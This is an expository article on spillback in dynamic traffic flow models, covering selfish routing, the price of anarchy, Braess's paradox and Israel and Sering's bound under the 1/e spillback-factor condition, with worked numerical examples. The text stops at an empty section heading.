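# Steering selfish traffic to limit spillback: tolls, capacity limits and routing commitments in dynamic networks

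## The model: queues, full roads and selfish drivers

Spillback happens when a queue fills its road and blocks the roads feeding it. Drivers going to different places then get stuck in the same queue, and if everyone picks the fastest route for themselves, the network can become far slower than necessary. A planner who acts before the drivers do, by narrowing a road, charging a toll or directing some of the vehicles, might be able to prevent the worst of this.

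It is an open question how far such a planner can succeed. Israel and Sering (2020), in *The Impact of Spillback on the Price of Anarchy for Flows*, proved that on suitably limited networks selfish routing is worse than optimal routing by at most a bounded factor, provided every junction keeps more than 1/e (about 37%) of its incoming capacity. They asked whether a planner who moves first can enforce that condition. Making this question precise requires a model of roads that fill up, a model of how drivers choose routes, and a standard to compare the resulting traffic with.

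### Where the model comes from

A flow over time models traffic as a continuous fluid that takes time to cross each road and may wait in queues along the way. Ford and Fulkerson introduced the idea in the 1950s as an optimisation problem in which drivers do not choose their own routes. The goal is to route as much traffic as possible from a source to a destination within a given time.

The model's selfish drivers come from transport economics, where William Vickrey described a queue behind a single bottleneck in 1969. Small, in *The Bottleneck Model*, credits the formulation to that work. Four decades later Koch and Skutella, in *Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy for Flows Over Time*, put such a queue on every road of a network, with drivers who choose routes to arrive as early as possible. In their version a queue can grow without limit and takes up no room, so a road never blocks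 the one before it, however congested it gets.

Leon Sering and Laura Vargas Koch dropped that simplification in 2019 by giving each road a limited amount of space. Schmand (2021), in *Recent Developments in Mathematical Traffic Models*, calls this a huge breakthrough, because congestion in one part of a network could now spread back into another. Israel and Sering's results concern this spillback model, described below.

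When a car pulls away from the front of a real traffic jam, the gap it leaves takes a while to travel to the back. The plain spillback model leaves out this delay, so space that opens at the front of a full road is immediately available at the back. Vargas Koch (2020), in *Competitive variants of discrete and continuous flows over time*, refines the model by adding a backwards transit time to each road, which produces the stop-and-go patterns that engineers call kinematic waves.

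### Roads

The network consists of edges (one-way roads) that meet at junctions. Traffic enters at one junction, the source, at a constant rate r₀, and all of it wants to reach one other junction, the destination. Each edge has four fixed numbers:

- the transit time τ, which a driver needs to get from one end to the other when nothing is in the way;
- the inflow capacity ν⁺, the greatest rate at which traffic can enter;
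- the outflow capacity ν⁻, the greatest rate at which traffic can leave;
- the storage capacity σ, the greatest amount of traffic the edge can hold, moving and queued together.

Let F⁺(θ) be the total traffic that has entered an edge by time θ, and F⁻(θ) the total that has left. The load on the edge is the difference F⁺(θ) − F⁻(θ). The queue is F⁺(θ − τ) − F⁻(θ), that is, everything that has had time to drive to the far end, less what has already gone. A queue begins to form as soon as traffic reaches the far end faster than it can leave, and it sits there, at the exit. (Koch and Skutella put it at the entrance, which makes no difference as long as queues need no space.)

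An edge is full when its load equals its storage capacity. The limit on its inflow then drops from ν⁺ to the current outflow rate, if that is lower. *Spillback Changes the Long-Term Behavior of Dynamic Equilibria in Fluid Queuing Networks* (Ziemke, Sering and Nagel, 2023) gives an example. Traffic leaves the source at 6 units per second, spends one second on an approach road and then enters a street with a transit time of 1 second, an outflow capacity of 3 units per second and a storage capacity of 60 units. By second 20, traffic has been entering the street for 19 seconds and leaving it for 18. So 114 units have gone in, 54 have come out, and the remaining 60 fill the street. It can now take in only 3 units per second, while 6 keep arriving.

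Two technical assumptions keep the model well behaved. First, the storage capacity of every edge exceeds ν⁺ · τ, the most traffic that can be moving along it at once, so moving traffic alone can never fill an edge and a full edge always has a queue. Second, in the networks that Israel and Sering study, the edges leaving the source have unlimited storage and enough inflow capacity for all arriving traffic, so new traffic can always enter the network, however congested it is further along.

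### Junctions

Traffic cannot wait at junctions. Whatever leaves the incoming edges must enter the outgoing edges at the same instant, so when an outgoing edge is full, some of the incoming traffic has to slow down. Three rules determine which traffic slows down.

Fair allocation divides the shortage in proportion to outflow capacity. An edge's push rate is the rate at which it would discharge if nothing ahead held it back. If the edge has a queue, its push rate is its outflow capacity ν⁻; otherwise, it is the rate at which traffic reaches the exit, capped at ν⁻. The rule requires a single number c between 0 and 1 for the whole junction, such that every incoming edge discharges at the smaller of its push rate and c · ν⁻. The spillback factor c_v(θ) of junction v at time θ is the largest c that satisfies this condition.

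Suppose two roads with outflow capacities 4 and 2 merge into one. Both have queues, and the road ahead is full and discharging at rate 3. The junction must reduce the combined outflow from 6 to 3, so the spillback factor c satisfies 4c + 2c = 3, which gives c = 1/2. The larger road then discharges at rate 2 and the smaller at rate 1. If the smaller road instead has no queue and carries traffic at a rate of only 0.5, that traffic passes unhindered and the larger road gets the rest. Then 4c + 0.5 = 3, so c = 5/8. The factor measures the cut in capacity at the junction, which may not slow traffic on a lightly used road.

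The word "largest" in the definition matters when every incoming edge can discharge at its push rate. Many values of c would then satisfy the rule, and choosing the largest makes the spillback factor 1. A factor below 1 therefore always means that some incoming edge is discharging below its push rate.

Under the no-slack rule, such a slowdown can occur only if at least one outgoing edge is taking in traffic at its current limit. Even if the other outgoing edges are nearly empty, drivers heading for them still wait, because they share the incoming road with drivers heading for the full edge.

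The no-deadlock rule forbids full edges from forming a closed loop. In such a loop, traffic on each road would have to wait for space on the next, and nothing might ever move. Real cities do sometimes gridlock this way, but the model excludes the case by assumption, so its guarantees apply only to networks that keep moving.

Spillback factors vary between junctions and over time. A guarantee depends on the network's worst spillback factor, written c without an index, which is the minimum over all junctions, times and equilibria that selfish drivers might settle into. Israel and Sering's condition is that c exceeds 1/e.

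### Drivers

Each driver is an infinitely small particle of the fluid, and driver θ is the one who starts at the source at time θ. Drivers choose only their route, not their start time, and they want to arrive as early as possible.

For each junction v, let ℓ_v(θ) be the earliest time at which driver θ can get there, given what everyone else does. At the source this is simply θ. At any other junction it is the minimum, over all edges leading there from some junction u, of

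ℓ_u(θ) + τ + q(ℓ_u(θ)),

where q is the time the driver will wait in the queue of that edge after entering it at time ℓ_u(θ). Without spillback the waiting time is just the queue the driver finds at the exit, divided by the outflow capacity. With spillback it depends on how fast the queue moves while the driver stands in it, and that in turn depends on conditions further ahead.

An edge is active for driver θ if it attains this minimum, meaning it lies on a quickest route to its far end. A dynamic equilibrium, also called a Nash flow over time, is a flow over time in which all drivers, except possibly a set with zero volume, use only active edges, so none of them can arrive earlier by switching routes. With tolls, the same definition applies with "cheapest" in place of "quickest".

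Equivalently, the flow is an equilibrium exactly when, for every driver and every edge from u to v, the traffic that has entered the edge by time ℓ_u(θ) equals the traffic that has left it by time ℓ_v(θ). In other words, nobody overtakes, and drivers who start later never affect those who started earlier. One can therefore work out an equilibrium by letting drivers in one after another, each responding to the fixed choices of those who started earlier.

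The definition assumes that drivers have a lot of foresight, since they must know how long the queue on each road will be when they get there and how fast it will then move. Graf, Harks and Sering, whose work Israel and Sering mention, have studied an alternative in which drivers do not predict and instead reconsider their route at every junction. The results on spillback and the 1/e condition concern drivers with foresight.

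Sering and Vargas Koch proved that a dynamic equilibrium always exists in the spillback model. But nobody knows whether all equilibria of a network have the same arrival times, so a careful planner has to account for the worst equilibrium.

### Phases

An equilibrium evolves in phases. Within each phase, drivers split over the routes in fixed proportions, and traffic enters and leaves each edge at constant rates. These proportions and rates change abruptly when the next phase begins.

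The reason lies in how delays grow. Let ℓ'_v be the rate at which the arrival time at junction v increases with the starting time. If ℓ'_v = 2, drivers who start one second apart reach v two seconds apart, and congestion on the way there is getting worse. Let x' be the part of the inflow r₀ that chooses a particular edge leading to v. If the edge has a queue, it discharges at rate c_v · ν⁻, so the drivers who start within one second need x' / (c_v · ν⁻) seconds to pass its exit, and for them

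ℓ'_v = x' / (c_v · ν⁻).

If the edge has no queue, ℓ'_v is the larger of this quantity and ℓ'_u, the value at the previous junction. Drivers are content only if arrival times grow at the same rate along every edge into v that they use, and no more slowly along any active edge that they leave unused. Limits on the inflow into full edges determine the spillback factors.

These conditions depend only on which edges are active, which have queues, and how much traffic can enter the full ones. While these stay the same, a split that satisfies the conditions continues to satisfy them, and no driver has a reason to change. Then x', ℓ'_u and ℓ'_v are constant, so traffic enters the edge at a constant rate x'/ℓ'_u and leaves it at a constant rate x'/ℓ'_v.

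A phase ends when one of the facts changes, which happens in four cases: a new edge becomes active and opens another route, a queue empties, an edge becomes full, or the outflow of an already full edge changes and alters how much can enter it.

The network of Ziemke and colleagues shows most of this. The street that fills at second 20 leads into a second street, which has a transit time of 1 second, an outflow capacity of 2 and room for 30 units. A bypass around both streets takes 42 seconds. At first every driver takes the streets. Driver 20 reaches the start of the first street at second 22, after waiting one second on the approach road, which by now has a spillback factor of 1/2. 120 units of traffic have gone ahead of driver 20. The first driver left the second street at second 3, and 2 units per second follow, so driver 20 leaves it at second 63. The trip through both streets therefore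 takes 41 seconds, one less than the bypass.

By the same calculation, driver 21 reaches the first street at second 24 and leaves the second street at second 66, 42 seconds later. The bypass is now active. From then on, 2 units per second take the streets and 4 take the bypass, and the travel times on the two routes stay equal until driver 50, for whom a third route becomes active.

Such an account takes some practice to read, because its phases follow the order of the drivers and not the order of the clock. The first street fills at second 20, when driver 19 arrives there, and the second street fills at second 30, when driver 14 arrives there. In the order of the drivers, the second street therefore fills first, because driver 14 comes before driver 19.

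After driver 50, four phases lasting 3, 1, 7 and 7 seconds repeat in this network every 18 seconds for as long as traffic keeps coming. This would be impossible without spillback, because an equilibrium in the older model always reaches a final phase after a finite time, according to a proof by Olver and others that Ziemke and colleagues cite. With spillback, even a small network with steady inflow may never settle. Ziemke and colleagues saw the same oscillation when they ran the network in MATSim, a traffic simulation with individual vehicles. It became rarer as they let the simulated drivers choose more randomly, and it vanished in the long run when they averaged over many runs. So the cycle probably matters more for exact equilibria than for what one would measure on a street.

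For a finite amount of traffic, the example has finitely many phases because the phases do not get shorter. Israel and Sering described it as an open question whether phases in some other network could keep getting shorter, so that infinitely many occur within a finite time. Their proofs allow for this possibility.

### The standard of comparison

Judging an equilibrium requires knowing how well the traffic could have gone. Suppose a fixed volume M has to reach the destination. The completion time of a flow is the time when the last of this volume arrives. In an equilibrium nobody overtakes, so the completion time is the arrival time of the last driver to enter, who does so at time M/r₀.

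The quickest flow is the flow over time with the smallest completion time. The planner can build it from a static flow y, which assigns a constant rate y_e to each edge e, by splitting y into routes. The planner sends traffic down each route p at a fixed rate y_p from time 0 until T − τ_p, where τ_p is the route's total transit time, so that the last of it arrives by the deadline T. The route thus delivers y_p · (T − τ_p). Summed over all routes, this comes to T · |y| − Σ τ_e · y_e, where |y| is the total rate and the sum runs over the edges. For a given deadline, the planner chooses the rates that maximize this amount without exceeding any capacity, then searches for the deadline at which the maximum is exactly M.

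Suppose there are two separate routes, one taking 1 minute and carrying up to 2 units per minute, the other taking 3 minutes and carrying up to 1 unit per minute. Within a deadline of T minutes, they can deliver 2(T − 1) + (T − 3) = 3T − 5 units. Delivering 25 units therefore takes 10 minutes. The planner uses the short route for the first 9 minutes and the long one for the first 7, and no queue forms.

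Selfish drivers would not begin this way, because none of them has a reason to take the long route until the queue on the short one adds a 2-minute delay. By then, in a network with little storage, the queue may already have reached a junction where it blocks everyone.

The price of anarchy is the completion time of the worst dynamic equilibrium divided by that of the quickest flow. A value of 1 means that selfish driving does not delay the last arrival, and a value of 3 means that the last driver may arrive three times as late as necessary.

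Completion time depends only on the last arrival, which suits an evacuation or a delivery with a deadline. For everyday traffic, total delay, the sum of all drivers' arrival times, may be a better measure. Israel and Sering note that their upper bounds on the price of anarchy carry over to total delay. But when Koch and Skutella compared how much traffic had arrived by a fixed time, they found that even without spillback the equilibrium can be worse than the optimum by a factor that grows with the number of edges.

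### The planner as leader

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a move, and the others, the followers, respond to it. The game is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 wrote about markets that work this way. In much of the work on routing, both the leader and the followers choose routes. The leader chooses them for the share of vehicles it controls, and the remaining drivers choose their own.

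In *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder define the game more generally. Each player has a set of possible strategies, and the leader's set need not resemble the followers'. So the leader can be a planner who sets capacities or tolls, while the followers are drivers who choose routes. Israel and Sering describe such a planner, a system operator who lowers the capacities of edges, as a city administration does when it narrows a street. They call this arrangement "Stackelberg strategy-like".

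Drivers care about their own arrival, whereas the planner cares about the completion time, or about keeping the worst spillback factor above 1/e as a means to a good completion time. The planner also has to foresee how drivers will respond, and several equilibria may be possible. A policy implements a desired flow if that flow is one of the possible equilibria. In the stronger sense, it enforces a property if every possible equilibrium has it. Because the worst spillback factor is a minimum over all equilibria, the condition c > 1/e requires enforcement.

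## How one full road slows the whole network

Spillback can do serious damage in a network of only three roads. In the following example, 60 units of traffic enter an approach road at a rate of 3 units per minute. The approach road leads to a fork, from which a short road and a long road both lead to the destination.

| Road | Transit time (minutes) | Outflow capacity (units per minute) | Storage capacity (units) |
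|---|---|---|---|
| e1, approach | 0 | 3 | unlimited |
| e2, short | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| e3, long | 2 | 2.4 | ample |

The example comes from Israel and Sering (2020), who give the short road a variable capacity ε and the long road a capacity of 3. Here ε is 0.6 and the long road's capacity is 2.4, so the two roads together can carry exactly the 3 units per minute that arrive. Reducing the long road's capacity affects neither the equilibrium nor the quickest flow, because neither ever sends more than 2.4 units per minute down that road.

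### The two-road example

At first every driver takes the short road. It receives 3 units per minute and lets out 0.6, so its queue grows by 2.4 units per minute and fills the road after a quarter of a minute, when it holds 0.6 units. A driver who joins the queue at that moment waits 0.6/0.6 = 1 minute, which is still a minute less than the long road takes.

The short road never holds more than 0.6 units, and it always discharges at 0.6 units per minute because only the destination lies beyond it. For a driver at the fork, the short road therefore takes at most 1 minute, however bad the traffic gets, while the long road takes 2, so everyone chooses the short road. Now that it is full, the short road accepts only 0.6 units per minute, and the other 2.4 units per minute form a second queue on the approach road. The spillback factor at the fork is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

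This second queue doesn't make the long road more attractive, since drivers have to get through it whichever road they plan to take. Someone who starts at minute 10 reaches the fork at minute 49 and can arrive at minute 50 by the short road or at minute 51 by the long one. The last driver starts at minute 20 and arrives at minute 100, after an 80-minute trip, and the long road stays empty throughout. Every equilibrium has the same completion time, because the long road is never a quickest route.

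The quickest flow sends 0.6 units per minute down the short road and 2.4 down the long one. In the first 2 minutes only the short road delivers anything, 1.2 units in total. After that, traffic arrives at the full rate of 3, and the last of it gets there at

2 + (60 − 1.2)/3 = 21.6 minutes.

The price of anarchy is 100/21.6, or about 4.6.

Almost all of this loss comes from the limit on storage. If the queue on the short road took up no space, as in Koch and Skutella's model, it would reach 1.2 units after half a minute. The wait would then be 2 minutes, drivers would start to split between the roads in a ratio of 0.6 to 2.4, and every later trip would take 2 minutes. The last driver would arrive at minute 22, only 0.4 minutes later than in the quickest flow.

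Widening a short road can make it fill up before the wait on it is long enough for any driver to take the long one. Sering and Vargas Koch (2018) introduced their model in *Nash Flows over Time with Spillback* with a network of the same shape. Traffic enters at rate 3. The approach road takes 1 minute, the short road takes 1 minute and has room for 8 units, and the long road takes 7 minutes. When the short road has an outflow capacity of 1, the wait on it reaches 6 minutes before the road is full. The two roads are then equally quick, so drivers divide between them, and every trip from then on takes 8 minutes.

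When the short road is widened to an outflow capacity of 2, its queue grows more slowly and moves faster. The road is full at minute 7, but a driver who enters it then needs 4 minutes to get through, compared with 7 on the long road. Nobody therefore takes the long road, so 1 unit per minute backs up onto the approach and travel times grow without limit. Drivers who start in the first 12 minutes do at least as well as before the widening, and all later drivers do worse.

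### How large the loss can get

In the two-road example, suppose the short road's outflow capacity and storage capacity are both ε, and the long road has the remaining capacity, 3 − ε. When the short road is full, the wait on it is ε/ε = 1 minute for any ε, so no driver takes the long road. The equilibrium takes 60/ε minutes, while the quickest flow takes 2 + (60 − 2ε)/3 minutes.

| ε | Spillback factor | Equilibrium (minutes) | Quickest flow (minutes) | Price of anarchy |
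|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 100 | 21.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.06 | 0.02 | 1,000 | 21.96 | 45.5 |
| 0.006 | 0.002 | 10,000 | 21.996 | 454.6 |

As ε shrinks, the price of anarchy grows without bound. The quickest flow hardly changes, because a short road with so little capacity contributes almost nothing to it. But the drivers still choose that road, and its capacity limits how quickly all of them can get through.

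Few road networks avoid this pattern. Israel and Sering point out that the construction works on every network that contains the two-road graph as a minor, meaning that deleting edges and merging junctions can reduce the network to that graph. On any such network, some choice of transit times and capacities makes the price of anarchy at least proportional to 1/ν, where ν is the smallest outflow capacity. A planner therefore usually can't rule out a large loss from the network's layout alone.

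To test whether the trouble comes from one road's very small capacity, Israel and Sering looked at networks in which every edge has an outflow capacity of 1, and every edge that does not start at the source also has an inflow capacity and a storage capacity of 1. They replaced the approach road with k parallel edges and the long road with k − 1 parallel edges, kept a single short edge, and let traffic enter at rate k.

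Suppose each long edge takes 1 minute and the others take no time. The short edge accepts 1 unit per minute and passes it on immediately, so drivers at the fork always prefer it, and everyone else queues on the approach edges. The spillback factor is 1/k. Delivering k + 2 units takes k + 2 minutes in equilibrium, whereas the quickest flow uses all the edges and takes 2 + 1/k minutes. With k = 100, the network has 200 edges, and the equilibrium takes 102 minutes while the quickest flow takes 2.01. The loss grows in proportion to the number of edges.

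(The published calculation uses 2 minutes for the long edges and gets a ratio of (k + 2)/3, which is also linear. Strictly speaking, the model's storage rule requires a transit time slightly below 1, but this barely affects the numbers.)

Both constructions have a fork where one exit can take only a small part of the incoming traffic and all drivers want that exit. The spillback factor measures exactly this, so it is a more promising basis for a guarantee than the size of the smallest road.

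### Deleting a road

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess described networks in which adding a road makes selfish traffic slower. The Braess ratio measures the severity of this paradox by dividing the full network's equilibrium completion time by the lowest equilibrium completion time achievable by deleting edges. A ratio above 1 means that deleting some edges makes traffic finish sooner.

In the two-road example, removing the short road means that the last driver arrives at minute 27 instead of minute 100, so the Braess ratio is about 3.7. All drivers then take the long road, which delivers 2.4 units per minute from minute 2 onward. As ε shrinks, the completion time falls towards 22 minutes without the short road but goes to infinity with it. Israel and Sering conclude that the Braess ratio is unbounded even on this small graph.

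Without spillback, the paradox needs a larger network. It was already known to be more severe for flows over time than in the classical static model, where the ratio is at most half the number of junctions. *Braess's Paradox for Flows Over Time* (Macko, Larson and Steskal, 2010) constructs networks with n junctions in which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to n − 1, measured by the longest travel time of any driver rather than the completion time.

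In their network, the junctions lie in a row. A link with no transit time leads from each junction to the next, and each link has slightly less capacity than the one before. From every junction except the last, a detour with transit time T leads straight to the destination. The first drivers all follow the row, and queues form on all its links. When the total wait reaches T, some drivers start taking the first detour. This reduces the inflow to the first link to roughly its capacity, so the queue there stops growing but remains.

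Drivers who stay in the row still wait in that queue. The queues further along keep growing until the wait there also reaches T and drivers start using the second detour. The same then happens at the next junction. By the end, a trip takes almost (n − 1) · T. Deleting the last link of the row spreads drivers over the detours from the start, so no queue forms and every trip takes T.

This mechanism requires drivers to face new choices partway along a route. Macko and colleagues proved that the paradox cannot occur on chains of parallel paths, where drivers choose among separate routes to one junction, then among separate routes to the next. They also conjectured exactly on which networks it can never occur.

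Chen, Deng and Wang (2026) proved the conjecture in *Network Topology That Excludes Braess's Paradox and Maintains Monotonicity*. A network is immune exactly when it can be divided into consecutive blocks where drivers choose a route only at the entrance of each block. Past the entrance, routes within a block may merge, but every junction has only one way out.

The two-road graph passes this test because the approach road is one block and the two roads after the fork are another. Deleting a road from it never lowers the longest travel time without spillback, whatever the capacities, but with spillback the Braess ratio has no upper limit. The contrast is even sharper by the measure that Macko and colleagues used. If traffic keeps coming and the long road has a capacity of 3, as in the original example, travel times increase forever with the short road open and stay at 2 minutes with it closed.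 A planner who used the older theory to check a network for the paradox would therefore miss this case.

### More traffic on the same network

All these unbounded losses come from changing the network. Israel and Sering proved that if the network stays the same and only the volume M grows, the price of anarchy remains below a constant.

The quickest flow needs at least M/r₀ to finish, since traffic cannot arrive before it has entered, so its completion time grows at least linearly with M. The equilibrium completion time grows at most linearly with M, because arrivals never fall below some minimum rate, however far congestion spreads. This minimum exists because the spillback factors on any given network have a positive lower limit, which depends on the capacities and the number of edges but not on M. The argument also covers networks where the equilibrium oscillates forever.

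In the two-road example with ε = 0.6, the price of anarchy is 4.63 for 60 units and 4.96 for 600. As the volume grows, it approaches 5, which is the inflow divided by the equilibrium's arrival rate (3/0.6). With ε = 0.006, the limit is 500. The theorem guarantees that the price of anarchy stays bounded as the volume grows, but the bound may be far too large to be useful in practice.

### A network that spillback speeds up

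Spillback does not always make things worse. Israel and Sering give an example in which it shortens the completion time. Traffic enters at rate 4 and can follow a main road with three stretches, none of which takes any time to drive. Their outflow capacities are 2, 1 and 0.5. The last stretch has room for only 0.125 units, and storage elsewhere is unlimited. Three detours lead to the destination:

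- detour A, from the source, takes 11 minutes and has capacity 2;
- detour B, from the end of the first stretch, takes 9 minutes and has capacity 2;
- detour C, from the end of the second stretch, takes 1 minute and has capacity 0.5.

If queues take up no space, the equilibrium has four phases:

| Start times | Arrival times | Routes in use | Arrival rate | End of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 2 | main road | 0.5 | C becomes active |
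| 0.25 to 3.33 | 2 to 14.33 | main road, C | 1 | A becomes active |
| 3.33 to 5.33 | 14.33 to 17 | main road, C, A | 3 | B becomes active |
| from 5.33 | from 17 | all | 4 | none |

With spillback, the phases are different:

| Start times | Arrival times | Routes in use | Arrival rate | End of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.06 | 0 to 0.5 | main road | 0.5 | last stretch is full |
| 0.06 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 12 | main road | 0.5 | B becomes active |
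| 1.5 to 2 | 12 to 13 | main road, B | 2 | A becomes active |
| from 2 | from 13 | main road, B, A | 4 | none |

The last stretch fills when the wait on it is only a quarter of a minute, so detour C, which takes a full minute, never becomes worthwhile. The same effect keeps drivers off the long road in the two-road example. But here the queue backs up onto the second stretch, which lies beyond the turn-off to detour B. The longer queue there makes detour B more attractive, so drivers start using it at minute 1.5 instead of minute 5.33.

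The early switch matters because it limits the queue on the first stretch. In the final phase of either equilibrium, traffic enters that stretch exactly as fast as it can leave, so the queue stops growing or shrinking. Without spillback, the wait is 2.67 minutes, and the 9 minutes on detour B bring the trip to 11.67 minutes. With spillback, the queue has less time to grow, so the wait is 2 minutes and the trip takes 11.

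Only late drivers benefit from spillback. Someone who starts at minute 1.5 arrives at minute 12 with spillback and at minute 7 without it. But once the volume exceeds 40/3, or about 13.3 units, spillback makes completion earlier, by at most two thirds of a minute. For 60 units, the completion time falls from 26.67 minutes to 26.

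## The efficiency guarantee and the 1/e threshold

The constant that limits the price of anarchy on a fixed network depends on all its capacities and can be enormous. For saturated networks, Israel and Sering give a bound that depends only on the worst spillback factor c. A network is saturated if the quickest flow uses every road at its full outflow capacity, so that ν⁻_e = y_e for every edge e, and if the total rate |y| equals the inflow r₀. Their Theorem 5 states that if c > 1/e on such a network, then

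price of anarchy ≤ ce / (ce − 1).

Here e is Euler's number, about 2.718. As a subscript, e still stands for an edge.

The two-road example is saturated, but its spillback factor of 0.2 is below 1/e, so the theorem gives no bound for it.

### The case without spillback

The theorem extends a result from *A Stackelberg Strategy for Routing Flow over Time* (Bhaskar, Fleischer and Anshelevich, 2010), which proved that the price of anarchy on saturated networks is at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, when queues take up no space. In that case every spillback factor is 1, and setting c = 1 in the newer bound gives the older one.

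An example from their paper is small enough to check the proof on. In it, 5.5 units of traffic enter at a rate of 3 per minute, and four roads are available:

| Road | From | To | Transit time (minutes) | Capacity (units per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, first stretch | source | junction | 0 | 2 |
| Main road, second stretch | junction | destination | 0 | 1 |
| Side road | junction | destination | 1 | 1 |
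| Bypass | source | destination | 1 | 1 |

The quickest flow uses all four roads at full capacity. It delivers 3T − 2 units by minute T, so it finishes at minute 2.5. The equilibrium has three phases:

| Start times | Arrival times | Routes in use | Arrival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1.5 | main road | 1 |
| 0.5 to 0.83 | 1.5 to 2 | main road, bypass | 2 |
| 0.83 to 1.83 | 2 to 3 | all | 3 |

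The last driver arrives at minute 3, so the price of anarchy is 3/2.5 = 1.2.

### From waiting times to delay

Let T_opt be the completion time of the quickest flow and T_f that of an equilibrium. In the quickest flow, each route p delivers y_p · (T_opt − τ_p), so the total volume is

M = r₀ · T_opt − Σ y_p · τ_p.

In the equilibrium, the last driver starts at time M/r₀ and arrives at T_f. No other route would have been quicker, so for every route p

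T_f ≤ M/r₀ + τ_p + Q_p,

where Q_p is the total time this driver would spend in queues along route p.

Now multiply each of these inequalities by y_p and add them up. The rates y_p sum to r₀, so the left side becomes r₀ · T_f. On the right, M + Σ y_p · τ_p equals r₀ · T_opt by the first equation. What remains is Σ y_p · Q_p. Each edge appears in this sum with the combined rate of all routes through it, which is y_e, and on a saturated network y_e equals ν⁻_e. If Q_e is the last driver's wait on edge e, then

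T_f − T_opt ≤ (1/r₀) · Σ ν⁻_e · Q_e.

So the delay is at most the sum of all the waits, each multiplied by the ratio of its road's capacity to the inflow. In the four-road network, the last driver would wait 1/6 of a minute on the first stretch of the main road, 1 minute on the second and 1/6 of a minute on the bypass. The weighted sum is (2 · 1/6 + 1 · 1 + 1 · 1/6)/3 = 0.5 minutes, which equals the delay because all routes are equally quick for this driver.

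Israel and Sering make the same comparison phase by phase and use saturation in three places: to make the rates y_p sum to r₀, to replace y_e by ν⁻_e, and to ensure that traffic never arrives faster than it enters. Without saturation, arrivals can briefly exceed the inflow. *Optimizing the Steady-State Travel Time of Nash Flows over Time* (Dahlmeier, Paschmanns and colleagues, 2026) describes a small "pulse gadget" in which this happens.

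The shorter derivation above needs only the first of these. A road's rate in the quickest flow never exceeds its capacity, and waits are never negative, so the inequality still holds if some roads are wider than the quickest flow requires. This relaxation is calculated from the published material and is not part of the theorem as stated. It would let a planner leave spare capacity on some roads, provided the quickest flow still uses the whole inflow and the planner measures c on the network with those wider roads.

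### Splitting the delay by phase

Waits build up over the phases of the equilibrium. In phase i, traffic arrives at the destination at a constant rate κ_i. During one minute, r₀ units start, and they need r₀/κ_i minutes to arrive. This gives the growth rate of arrival times at the destination:

ℓ'_t = r₀/κ_i.

Write a_i = κ_i/r₀ for the arrival rate as a fraction of the inflow. If the arrivals of phase i take Δ_i minutes, then the drivers concerned all started within a_i · Δ_i minutes. For each minute of starting time, the wait on edge e grows by q'_e, so over the whole phase it grows by q'_e · a_i · Δ_i. Inserting this into the bound on the delay gives

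T_f − T_opt ≤ Σ s_i · Δ_i, where s_i = (a_i/r₀) · Σ ν⁻_e · q'_e.

The number s_i, which we might call the phase's delay share, limits how much each minute of arrivals adds to the delay. In the four-road network, it is 0.28 in the first phase, 0.17 in the second and 0 in the third. The first phase has 1.5 minutes of arrivals and the second has 0.5, so the total delay is again half a minute (0.28 × 1.5 + 0.17 × 0.5 ≈ 0.5).

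The durations Δ_i add up to at most T_f. If no delay share exceeds some number S below 1, then T_f − T_opt ≤ S · T_f, and the price of anarchy is at most 1/(1 − S). Bhaskar and colleagues describe the worst case similarly, with all phase changes happening either at the very start or together at one later moment, so that a single bad phase lasts throughout.

If there are finitely many phases, one of them has the largest delay share, and the proof can continue with that phase. Bhaskar and colleagues implicitly assumed that the number of phases is finite, but nobody had proved it. Israel and Sering avoid this assumption. They first show that the delay shares stay below some finite limit, because spillback factors on a given network cannot get arbitrarily close to 0. The shares therefore have a least upper bound, though possibly no phase attains it. For any error ε > 0, some phase comes within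 ε of this bound. They complete the proof for that phase and then let ε go to 0.

### How fast queues can grow

It remains to limit the delay share of a single phase. The growth rate ℓ' of arrival times is 1 at the source and 1/a_i at the destination. On an edge from u to v with a queue, the traffic x'_e that chooses the edge equals c_v · ν⁻_e · ℓ'_v, and the wait grows at rate q'_e = ℓ'_v − ℓ'_u. Together,

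c_v · ν⁻_e · q'_e = x'_e · (1 − ℓ'_u/ℓ'_v).

On edges that have no queue or that nobody uses, both sides are 0.

Adding this up over all edges is easiest route by route. For any positive number z, 1 − 1/z is at most ln z. Each bracket is therefore at most ln ℓ'_v − ln ℓ'_u, and along a route these differences add up to ln(1/a_i), because all the intermediate terms cancel. Since r₀ units of traffic choose some route in each minute of starting time,

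Σ c_v · ν⁻_e · q'_e ≤ r₀ · ln(1/a_i).

Without spillback, every c_v is 1 and the delay share is at most a_i · ln(1/a_i). With spillback, Israel and Sering replace each factor c_v by c_i, the smallest one in the phase, and divide by it:

s_i ≤ (a_i/c_i) · ln(1/a_i).

The spillback factor enters the bound here. When a road discharges at half its capacity, the same queue takes twice as long to clear, so the same traffic can cause twice the delay.

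However, replacing c_v by c_i is not always justified. It lowers the left side if all waits are growing, but if a wait is shrinking, its term is negative, and a smaller factor makes that term less negative. Waits do shrink in some equilibria, such as in the four-road network, where the wait on the first stretch falls from 0.25 to 0.17 minutes after drivers start using the bypass. The replacement has no effect there because all the factors are 1.

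With spillback the step can fail, as in the following modified version of the network. Traffic enters at rate 5 through an approach road with an outflow capacity of 5. The main road and the bypass both begin at the end of this approach. The main road has two stretches, with capacities 3 and 2. The bypass takes 1 minute, has an inflow capacity of 2.5 and an outflow capacity of 2, and has room for 2.6 units. The side road has a capacity of 1 and is so long that drivers don't use it until much later. Storage elsewhere is ample.

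The bypass fills soon after drivers start using it. The spillback factor at the end of the approach road then drops to 0.8, while the wait on the first stretch of the main road is still shrinking. At this point the sum Σ c_v · ν⁻_e · q'_e is 0.58, and replacing every spillback factor with 0.8 raises it to 0.67. The final estimate still holds in this phase, because r₀ · ln(1/a_i) is 1.12, but the published proof doesn't show that it always holds.

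For c < 1, the proof is therefore complete only for equilibria in which a queue never shrinks at a junction whose spillback factor is above the worst in that phase. The theorem may well be true without this condition, but the proof would need repair. The figures below are based on the theorem as stated.

### Where 1/e comes from

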